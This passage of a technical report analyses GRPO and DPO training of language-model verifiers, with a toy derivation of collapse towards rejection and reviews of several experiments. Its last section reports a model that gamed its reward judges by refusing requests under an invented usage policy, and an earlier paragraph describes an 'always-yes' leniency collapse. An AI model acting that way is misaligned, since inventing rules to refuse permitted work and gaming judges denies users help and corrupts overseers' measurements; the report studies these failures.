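The following original derivation shows why the ratio matters. Split the log-odds of "correct" into two parts:

z = u + b

Here u depends on the answer, and b is the verifier's general readiness to say "correct". A correct answer has u+, an answer to be rejected has u-, and the gap u+ − u- measures how well the verifier tells them apart. Suppose training uses n+ correct answers and n- answers to be rejected, with large groups of bare verdicts. GRPO pushes log-odds up with weight s+ on each correct answer and down with weight s- on each rejected one. Since b raises both log-odds equally, the push on it is

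**n+ s+ − n- s-**

Now suppose the verifier already rejects nearly everything. Both acceptance rates are tiny, so s = sqrt(p(1 − p)) is close to sqrt(p), which is close to e^(z/2). The ratio of the two spreads is then

s+ / s- ≈ e^((u+ − u-)/2)

The bias b has cancelled. Training pulls the verifier back only if this ratio exceeds n-/n+, which means

**u+ − u- > 2 ln(n-/n+)**

With three negatives per positive, the gap must exceed 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, to move the verifier away from rejecting everything. With equal numbers, the threshold is zero, so any positive gap is enough.

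For a given gap, s+/s- is at most the value above. If the gap is below the limit, the push on b is therefore negative wherever the verifier starts, so the verifier drifts towards rejecting everything, even if it initially favours neither verdict.

For example, suppose the verifier accepts correct answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, a gap of 0.81 in log-odds. Both spreads are 0.49, so with one correct answer and three wrong ones, the push on b is 0.49 − 3 × 0.49 = −0.98. After b has fallen by 4, the acceptance rates are 2.7% and 1.2%, and the spreads are 0.16 and 0.11. The push is still negative, at −0.17. At the same acceptance rates, it would be +0.05 with one answer of each kind.

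A verifier with a gap at the limit of 2.2 and the best possible b would be right 75% of the time on each kind of answer, which is exactly how often constant rejection is right on this mix. Less accurate verifiers drift at lower ratios of negatives to positives, so an untrained verifier is the most vulnerable. A verifier that can reach only 55% on each kind has a gap of 0.4 and drifts at 1.22 negatives per positive, while one that can reach 85% has a gap of 3.5 and can withstand up to 5.7.

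A gap above the limit prevents full collapse but still leaves the verifier biased towards rejection when negatives outnumber positives. With a gap of 3 and three negatives per positive, the verifier settles at accepting 35% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. With the same gap and equal numbers of positives and negatives, it accepts 82% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones.

Other training methods have different limits. The table assumes three negatives per positive, except in the second row.

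| Method | Push on b | Gap needed to pull the verifier back |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, large groups | n+ s+ − n- s- | 2.2 |
| GRPO, equal numbers | s+ − s- | Any positive gap |
| GRPO with the class weights from *RL Tango* | √n+ · s+ − √n- · s- | 1.1 |
| Policy gradient without division by s | n+ s+² − n- s-² | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the right verdict (cross-entropy loss) | n+ (1 − p+) − n- p- | None |

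*RL Tango* weights each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its number of answers, which halves the limit but doesn't remove it. Weights inversely proportional to the number itself would have the same effect on b as equal numbers of answers in each class.

Yang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the fourth row applies to their experiment. In this model, their verifier would collapse if its gap was below 1.1, which corresponds to 63% accuracy on each kind of answer. PPO as Jiang and colleagues use it also doesn't divide by the standard deviation for each prompt, so it belongs in the same row if its estimate of the expected reward is accurate. The toy model therefore gives no reason to expect PPO to collapse more easily than GRPO on the same data.

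Under imitation, by contrast, a verifier that rejects everything keeps learning, because each correct answer pushes b up with a weight near 1 while the wrong answers hardly push it down. With no gap at all, imitation settles at p = 0.25, the true share of correct answers. A developer who counts only the more likely verdict would miss this learning and still see only rejections.

DPO on verdict pairs also pulls the verifier back eventually, but possibly too late to matter. For a verifier with no gap and a reference probability of 0.5, the two sides balance when b has fallen by (ln 3)/β. With β = 1, p again ends at 0.25, but with β = 0.1, b falls by 11 and p ends at about 0.00002. The log-odds loss on answer pairs has no effect on b, so it neither causes nor corrects this drift.

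Wrong labels make unbalanced training riskier. Pan and colleagues found that only about 70% of TTRL's majority answers were right for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Suppose 30% of the positives are actually wrong answers that the verifier can't tell from the negatives. With three negatives per positive, the gap needed rises from 2.2 to 2.7. With equal numbers, the mislabelled positives cancel some of the negatives, and any gap above zero is still enough. This may help explain why PAG was stable with true labels but not with majority votes, though only if the baseline had more negatives than positives.

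The model simplifies by holding the gap fixed, whereas training also widens it. For a verifier that starts with no gap and has three negatives per positive, the log-odds of correct answers fall at first only if the parameter that separates the answers learns less than half as fast as b. Such a difference in speed is plausible early on, since a model can learn to write "wrong" more often much faster than it can learn to find mistakes. As the verifier collapses, both spreads shrink, so the gap also widens more slowly.

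When groups are small and acceptance is very rare, a group's expected update is proportional to p instead of sqrt(p), which lowers the limit from 2.2 to 1.1. But the verifier also receives almost no signal. *RL Tango* samples five outputs per prompt, so if p+ = 0.01, 95% of groups on correct answers contain only rejections. Balancing the data after a collapse would therefore work slowly, so it is better to balance from the start.

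*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* enforces equal numbers of each label in every small batch, not just over the whole run. The toy model supports this choice. The mix of labels changes as the model improves, so an unbalanced run would push b down early and up later. Equal totals over the run would not help if the verifier had already collapsed early on.

A verifier can also collapse towards accepting everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse" in a model whose own verdicts serve as the reward for its responses. The model can raise its reward by becoming more lenient, without writing better responses. In the toy model, every answer would push b up. Balancing correct and wrong answers can't prevent this, because the reward doesn't depend on which answers are correct. CoVerRL avoids the direct incentive to be lenient by rewarding verdicts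 that match a label from the vote.

### When GRPO favours the weaker side

Pan and colleagues claim that balanced GRPO has a further benefit, which they call an auto-curriculum. If the verifier handles one kind of answer worse than the other, training is supposed to give that kind more weight until the two are level. In their example, p+ > p- ≥ 0.5, so the verifier accepts correct answers confidently but is unsure about wrong ones. The wrong answers then have the larger spread and get more weight.

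The general condition follows from the factorisation used earlier for equal spreads:

s+² − s-² = (p+ − p-) · (1 − p+ − p-)

The verifier is right with probability p+ on the correct answer and 1 − p- on the rejected one. The second factor is positive if the verifier does worse on the correct answer and negative if it does worse on the rejected one. The larger spread therefore falls on the answer it judges less accurately exactly when p+ > p-, that is, when the verifier already ranks the two answers in the right order. Neither p+ nor p- has to be above 0.5.

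| p+ | p- | Right on the correct answer | Right on the rejected answer | s+ | s- | Side with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 95% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.50 | Weaker |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 40% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.30 | Weaker |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.10 | Weaker |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 60% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.10 | Stronger |

In the last row, the verifier almost never rejects the wrong answer, yet GRPO gives the correct answer about five times the weight of the wrong one. The update on the wrong answer still pushes towards rejecting it, but the net push on b is +0.39, which makes the verifier more likely to accept both answers.

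In the third row, the relative weights favour the weaker side, as claimed, but this helps little because the verifier learns very slowly on both sides. The wrong answer gets three times the weight of the correct one, but its weight is still only a fifth of the maximum of 0.5. Most groups of eight verdicts on the wrong answer would also be unanimous.

Many verifiers often accept wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a language model on judging its own answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The model flagged only 9–13% of the wrong answers, although nearly every answer it flagged was wrong. How much GRPO could improve such a verifier depends on how much its verdicts on the same answer vary. If it accepted each wrong answer with probability 0.89, the spread would be 0.31, which would give GRPO plenty of signal to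 train on. But every spread would be zero if it always accepted the same 89% of wrong answers and always rejected the rest.

### Matched proficiency and the filtering rates

The DPO comparison in Pan and colleagues' appendix assumes matched proficiency. In the toy model, training on equal numbers of correct and rejected answers leads to this state, because with a positive gap the push on b is zero only when p- = 1 − p+. The assumption is therefore a reasonable description of where balanced training tends to go, but a verifier may not get there, particularly when one b has to serve many questions with different gaps.

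The filtering rates that Pan and colleagues measured look far from matched. If the rates given earlier applied to single verdicts, the verifier would accept 95% of correct answers but reject at most half of the wrong ones.

However, the filter takes a vote over up to eight verdicts. A rough conversion to single-verdict rates assumes eight independent verdicts, each with the same chance of being "correct". Under that assumption, discarding 5% of right answers implies that a single verdict accepts them about 81% of the time. The filter caught 22% of wrong answers early in training, which implies that a single verdict rejects them about 31% of the time. It later caught close to 50%, which implies about 44%. The verifier would still be much better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, but late in training the spreads would be 0.39 for right answers and 0.50 for wrong ones,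 a much smaller imbalance than the raw filtering rates suggest.

These wrong answers also differ from the verifier's training negatives, because they are mistakes the model makes repeatedly, while the training negatives are its rarest answers. The verifier could therefore have matched proficiency on its training pairs and still miss half of the errors the filter is meant to catch. The filtering rates neither confirm nor refute the assumption. Testing it would require the acceptance rates for the training negatives, measured separately from those for the positives.

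## What experiments found about verifiers trained by each method

A direct test of the equivalence would train two copies of a verifier on the same sampled verdicts, one with GRPO and one with DPO. Venkatkrishna and colleagues came close with code verifiers, but they used a separate set of verdicts for each method. Experiments that use only one method, such as those on CoVerRL, measure how useful the resulting verifiers are but can't test the equivalence.

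### Choosing the one correct program

Each code verifier is given a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, exactly one of which passes every test, and generates reasoning followed by a choice of program, rather than accepting or rejecting a single answer. A random choice is right 32.1% of the time. The training set has 50,000 such lists of candidates, in which the wrong programs pass at most half of the tests.

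Four test sets use problems that don't appear in training. One resembles the training lists, and another contains programs written by stronger models. The third, the hard set, has wrong programs that are nearly right, the best of which passes 70–90% of the tests. The fourth, the adversarial set, adds misleading text, such as a claim that a wrong program is the official solution. The scores below are averages over the four sets unless stated otherwise.

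For GRPO, the current model writes 16 judgements of each list. A right choice earns 1, a wrong choice 0 and a badly formatted output −1. Training updates the model once per round of sampling, so clipping has no effect. For DPO, which uses β = 0.1, Venkatkrishna and colleagues built a stored set of pairs by sampling 100 judgements per list from the untrained models and pairing right judgements with wrong ones. These pairs consist of judgements, whereas Pan and colleagues' argument uses pairs of answers.

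The single-answer derivation applies to this task if p is the probability of naming the right program. Both methods should then start by raising the log-odds of that choice, provided DPO's pairs come from the model in training. Most of the pairs here don't, because the wrong judgements come in equal shares from models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so about two thirds of those that each model trains on come from the other two sizes. The derivation also assumes rewards of 0 or 1, but GRPO here adds a penalty for bad formatting. The two methods may therefore differ even in their first steps.

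Every method made 781 updates, but GRPO used 1,024 judgements per update (64 lists of 16), while DPO used 128 (64 pairs).

### GRPO against stored DPO pairs

The table gives the percentage of correct choices and the compute used per update. The compute figure for DPO includes sampling the stored set. The gaps are differences between unrounded scores.

| Model size | GRPO | DPO | Gap | GRPO cost | DPO cost |
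|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 44.4 | 21.1 | 23.3 | $7.81 | $5.95 |
| 7B | 65.1 | 55.9 | 9.2 | $15.10 | $6.40 |
| 14B | 80.5 | 73.9 | 6.7 | $36.99 | $7.09 |

Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that training on fresh samples matters less as models grow, though a gap remains at every size they tested. At 14B, the whole run costs roughly $5,500 with DPO and $28,900 with GRPO. At 1.5B, DPO saves little because sampling the stored set is a fixed cost.

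Much of the trend in the gap comes from verdicts that the smallest DPO model never reached. It often kept writing without stopping, and only 43% of its outputs contained a readable choice. The score counts the other 57% as wrong, which is how the model ended up below chance. Dividing each score by the share of readable outputs gives a rough accuracy for the verdicts that the models did reach:

| Model size | Readable, GRPO | Readable, DPO | Accuracy when readable, GRPO | Accuracy when readable, DPO |
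|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 99% | 43% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| 7B | 93% | 94% | 69.8% | 59.3% |
| 14B | 96% | 99% | 83.9% | 74.3% |

By this measure, the small DPO model was slightly ahead of GRPO, although it may have finished mainly on the easier lists. GRPO led by about 10 points at both 7B and 14B. The claim that fresh samples matter less at larger sizes therefore depends mostly on one model's failure to finish. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

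Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute that failure to the model's small capacity. The rewards may also have contributed, since GRPO penalised bad formatting and excessive length directly, while the DPO model could learn about them only from its preference pairs. The DPO loss is unlikely to be the whole cause, because a 1.5B model trained to imitate the correct judgements in the stored set did even worse, at 18.7%.

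Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning improved formatting, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They first trained judges to imitate the reasoning and scores of a larger model, then applied GRPO. After the imitation stage, 5–10% of outputs were malformed. GRPO reduced this to less than 1%, which they found accounted for most of its improvement. An RL-trained judge's advantage can therefore come partly from reliably finishing and stating a verdict.

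Unfinished outputs complicate the results on the hard set too. At 14B, DPO scored 67.6% there and GRPO 66.8%. Venkatkrishna and colleagues infer from this that on-policy training has no perceptible effect on generalisation from easy lists to hard ones. But almost 10% of GRPO's outputs on this set contained no readable choice, compared with 1% of DPO's. Among readable outputs, GRPO was right about 74% of the time and DPO 68%. GRPO's largest lead at this size was on the adversarial set, where it scored 83.7% and DPO 71.1%.

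A variant of GRPO helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data source. It samples judgements for 256 lists and then makes four updates, so the later updates use slightly outdated samples. It scored 39.0%, 55.5% and 75.3% at the three sizes, 5 to 10 points below ordinary GRPO and close to DPO at 7B and 14B. Outdated samples, rather than the loss, could therefore explain much of the gap between DPO and ordinary GRPO. However, the variant also used different clipping, so this evidence is only suggestive.

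### Failures and fresh samples

Two further methods use only right judgements. One imitates those in the stored set. The other, RAFT, samples new judgements before each update and imitates the right ones. With GRPO and DPO, they cover all four combinations of stored or fresh samples, with or without failures:

| Method | Samples | Learns from failures | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
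| Imitation | Stored | No | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| RAFT | Fresh | No | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| DPO | Stored | Yes | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| GRPO | Fresh | Yes | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

At 14B, learning from failures adds 15.3 points with stored samples and 13.3 with fresh ones. Fresh samples add 8.6 points without failures and 6.7 with them. Learning from failures also adds more than fresh samples at 7B, but fresh samples matter more at 1.5B. GRPO and DPO both learn from the contrast between right and wrong judgements but differ in sampling, so the results for the two larger models support the equivalence in practice. However, the four methods also differ in learning rates and other settings.

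GRPO's lead over RAFT is nearly constant, averaging 12.6 points. An original calculation shows that the average direction of the update can't explain it. Suppose a model samples judgements of one list and imitates every success. Successes occur with probability p and have an average gradient of ∇ log p, so the expected update is

p · ∇ log p = ∇p

For 0/1 rewards, GRPO's expected update is ∇p/s, which has the same direction as ∇p. Learning from failures as well as successes reduces the noise in the updates and changes how much weight each list gets, but it doesn't change the average direction of the update for a given list.

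How much weight each list gets in training can have a large effect on its own. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used RAFT to train a 14B model, either on every success or on at most five successes per list. The model scored 51.2% without the cap and 67.2% with it. With 16 samples per list, a list that the model gets right 90% of the time supplies about 14 successes, while one that it gets right 20% of the time supplies about three. The cap reduces the 14 to five, which gives harder lists a larger share of the training. Without the cap, the model overfitted to the easy lists.

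That 16-point difference is between two methods whose expected updates have the same direction on every list, and it is larger than the gap between the better version and GRPO. The equivalence mainly establishes this agreement in direction, so it is a poor basis for predicting how good the final verifier will be.

### Longer reasoning

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also varied how much reasoning they allowed during GRPO training. The first row is for models that write a short analysis. The other rows are for training that started from models that already produced long reasoning, with different token limits on that reasoning.

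| Reasoning and limit | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 4,096 | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| Long, 4,096 | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| Long, 8,192 | 42.6 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| Long, 16,384 | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

With the same token limit, changing the style of reasoning made little difference to the two smaller models but added 8.4 points at 14B. Raising the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens also helped the 14B model most, adding 11.6 points compared with 1.8 at 1.5B.

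Every row uses GRPO, so these results bear only on usefulness. Adding DPO runs at each length would have given more evidence about whether the two methods are equivalent. They should behave more alike when outputs are short, because DPO's weights depend on the wording of the reasoning. The match is closest when the output is only a verdict, but even the short analyses contain more than that.

### Ranking and selection in practice

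In the ranking test, the verifier compares every pair of programs in a list, and the programs are ordered by their number of wins. Kendall's τ measures how well this order agrees with the true one. On the scale used here, τ is 100 for a perfect order, 0 for an uninformative one and −100 for a reversed one.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.1 | 41.1 | 52.0 |
| DPO | 13.5 | 28.7 | 41.5 |
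| RAFT | 12.0 | 29.4 | 41.2 |

DPO's result at 1.5B is unreliable because the measure leaves out unreadable verdicts. At the other two sizes, GRPO leads DPO by 12.4 and 10.5 points. DPO and RAFT are level, although DPO was better at picking the single best program. The gap between GRPO and RAFT widens from 7.2 points at the smallest size to 11.7 at 7B, then narrows to 10.8 at the largest. It therefore does not grow steadily, although Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite it as evidence that failures become steadily more important for ranking as models grow.

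The differences shrank in a more realistic test. The verifiers chose among 16 programs that one 7-billion-parameter model had written for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Random choice would solve 15.6% of the problems and perfect choice 26.2%. Among the 14B verifiers, the one trained with GRPO reached 24.8% and the one trained with DPO reached 23.8%. Both 7B verifiers reached 22.8%. The margin of error on each figure is about 2.5 points.

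The 14B models trained with GRPO and DPO ranked differently on two outside benchmarks. On the code section of RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors, GRPO scored 80.8% and DPO 71.1%. On Themis-CodeRewardBench, which covers a wider range of coding tasks, GRPO scored 85.3% and DPO 85.8%. GRPO also came first when Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family. RAFT narrowly beat DPO in selection in that comparison, so the order of those two may depend on the starting model.

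### What earlier papers meant by a DPO verifier

In 2024, "DPO verifier" usually meant a model trained by direct preference optimisation on pairs of solutions, as in V-STaR. Hosseini and colleagues found that these verifiers outperformed the usual ones, which were trained to classify solutions, at least when training updated only a small set of added parameters. V-STaR as a whole, which also improves the generator, raised accuracy over earlier approaches by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming.

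Zhang and colleagues reported that generative verifiers outperform DPO verifiers. Their generative verifiers, called GenRM, learned by imitating correct verdicts, with or without reasoning first. When a reasoning verifier chose among solutions to grade-school problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. A verifier trained on those problems also raised the share solved in the much harder MATH500 set from 28% to 44.6%.

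The DPO verifiers in the GenRM comparison were of the V-STaR kind and never wrote a verdict, whereas those in the code experiments learned from pairs of written judgements. The GenRM result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the code experiments, where DPO beat imitation by 15 to 16 points at the two larger sizes. Neither V-STaR nor GenRM trained a verifier by reinforcement learning, so their results are not evidence for or against its equivalence to DPO.

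### How good CoVerRL's verifier is

Pan and colleagues trained verifiers with balanced GRPO but trained none with DPO for comparison, so their results show how useful balanced GRPO is but not how it compares with DPO. The main result is a large rise in verification accuracy. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

Accuracy alone can mislead here, because the models judge their own answers, and always giving the same verdict scores well when most of those answers are right or most are wrong. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before training, accuracy after training, and the accuracy that always answering "correct" or always answering "incorrect", whichever is better, would reach after training. The third number was calculated for this report from the models' first-attempt accuracy.

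| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 55.8, 81.2, 69.0 | 57.0, 77.2, 55.9 | 54.0, 86.5, 76.8 |
| AMC | 28.5, 64.4, 64.0 | 50.9, 76.2, 71.7 | 30.9, 70.9, 52.4 |
| AIME24 | 11.7, 48.9, 90.2 | 55.8, 75.6, 83.7 | 12.9, 58.8, 85.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.7, 57.9, 67.1 | 56.9, 55.2, 67.7 | 35.7, 58.4, 63.8 |

All three trained verifiers beat a baseline that always gives the same verdict on MATH500 and AMC, though Qwen3-1.7B-Base barely did so on AMC. None beat it on AIME24 or GPQA-Diamond, and Llama's accuracy fell slightly on GPQA-Diamond.

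The verifiers still learned something on the hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B rejected at most 14% of its wrong AIME24 answers before training and between 52% and 69% afterwards. On a test where 85% of answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 85% accurate but can't pick out a correct answer, so a less accurate verifier may be more useful. However, training on equal numbers of correct and rejected answers doesn't prepare a verifier for that imbalance.

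The verifiers also improved on answers from other sources. On a mathematics subset of RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge responses, Llama's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0, above the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct (66.2) and GPT-4 Turbo (67.3). Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 46.8 to 56.4 and Qwen2.5-7B from 49.7 to 60.9.

### Where CoVerRL's gains come from

CoVerRL's average first-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher across the three models than that of TTRL, which trains on majority answers without a verifier. After the models checked their answers and revised those they rejected, the advantage was 4.7 to 5.9 points. The first comparison better isolates the effect of training, because TTRL doesn't train a model to check or revise.

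Pan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table averages their results over the four benchmarks.

| Version | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoVerRL | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Without the question filter | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Without training on revisions | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| With the standard clipping limit | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| With a frozen verifier | 33.4 | 33.5 |
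| TTRL | 33.1 | 33.0 |

Excluding verification from the RL training removes almost all of the advantage over TTRL, even though the model still uses its verdicts to filter out doubtful questions. Training the verifier but removing the filter keeps most of the advantage after revision. Training the verifier therefore matters more than filtering with it. The experiment doesn't show which feature of that training matters, since none of these versions changes the balance between positive and negative verdicts.

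The clipping limit has almost as much effect. CoVerRL limits the growth of a success's probability to 28%, while TTRL used the standard 20%. With the standard limit in both methods, CoVerRL's lead falls from 3.8 to 1.3 points on the first attempt and from 5.7 to 1.7 after revision, so much of that lead depends on a setting unrelated to verification. TTRL collapsed when Pan and colleagues tried the looser limit on it, so the original comparison didn't simply deny TTRL an advantage.

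### Learning to verify alongside solving

Sareen and colleagues' method, RL^V, trains one model both to solve problems and to verify solutions. The verifier learns by imitation rather than by GRPO or DPO, so the results are evidence only about how useful a verifier is.

The baseline model had the same RL training but no training in verification. Each model wrote 512 solutions per problem and weighted the votes by its own judgements. The joint model scored about 4% higher on MATH500 and more than 10% higher on the physics problems in GPQA-Diamond. It matched the baseline on MATH500 with as little as 1/32 of the computation.

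A model can lose problem-solving ability as it gets better at verification. When Sareen and colleagues increased the weight of the verification loss in a model trained with GRPO to solve problems, verification accuracy rose from about 50% to 80%, but problem-solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With a leave-one-out method in place of GRPO, verification improved by the same amount, while problem-solving accuracy peaked at an intermediate weight and then declined slightly. For 0/1 rewards, the two RL methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each prompt, so this may be another case where the prompt weights matter more than the update direction the methods share.

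*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found a benefit from training on verification. On six mathematics benchmarks, it compared models trained only to judge their own solutions, using GRPO, with models trained only to solve problems.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
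|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained to verify had about the same average accuracy as models trained to solve, and they wrote much shorter solutions. Some individual benchmarks showed large differences in accuracy. At 7B parameters, training to solve gave better results on the AIME25 competition problems (18.1% against 11.7%), while training to verify gave better results on MATH500 (74.7% against 70.9%).

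In a separate test of the 1.5B model, majority voting over 32 solutions to MATH500 problems was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to verify. Training to verify helped, but matching training to solve means less when training to solve added only two points.

The researchers attribute the shorter solutions to better self-checking. When they gave the models partial solutions with planted mistakes, the model trained to verify recovered more often than the one trained to solve. This shows that verification training can improve error correction during problem-solving, but it doesn't establish that better error correction made the solutions shorter.

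The paper also argues that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to verify. Its researchers tracked how well the 1.5B model judged its own answers while it learned to solve problems, and found no matching improvement. A further test used solutions written by another model:

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
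| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The results for the two smaller models support the argument. In the 7B model, however, learning to solve problems improved verification almost as much as training on verification directly, so the claimed asymmetry may not hold for larger models.

Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average at 1.5B (22.7%) and 7B (40.3%). At 3B it reached 29.4%, about the same as verification training alone. Mixing both tasks into every update did worse than alternating at all three sizes. These results suggest that training a model to verify answers also helps it solve problems. They don't test the equivalence with DPO, because the experiments didn't include the same verifier trained with DPO.

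### When a verifier supplies the reward

A verifier with good test scores can still be a poor source of rewards. Liu and colleagues trained judges to reproduce the scores that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses to general instructions. On held-out responses, judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that scored immediately agreed with the larger model about equally closely.

Judges that reasoned and judges that didn't differed much more when they supplied the rewards for training another model. With judges that didn't reason, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. With judges that reasoned, both the rewards and the scores rose. The model had learned to exploit both the judge and gpt-oss-120b by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing benchmark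 judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a reasoning judge beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.
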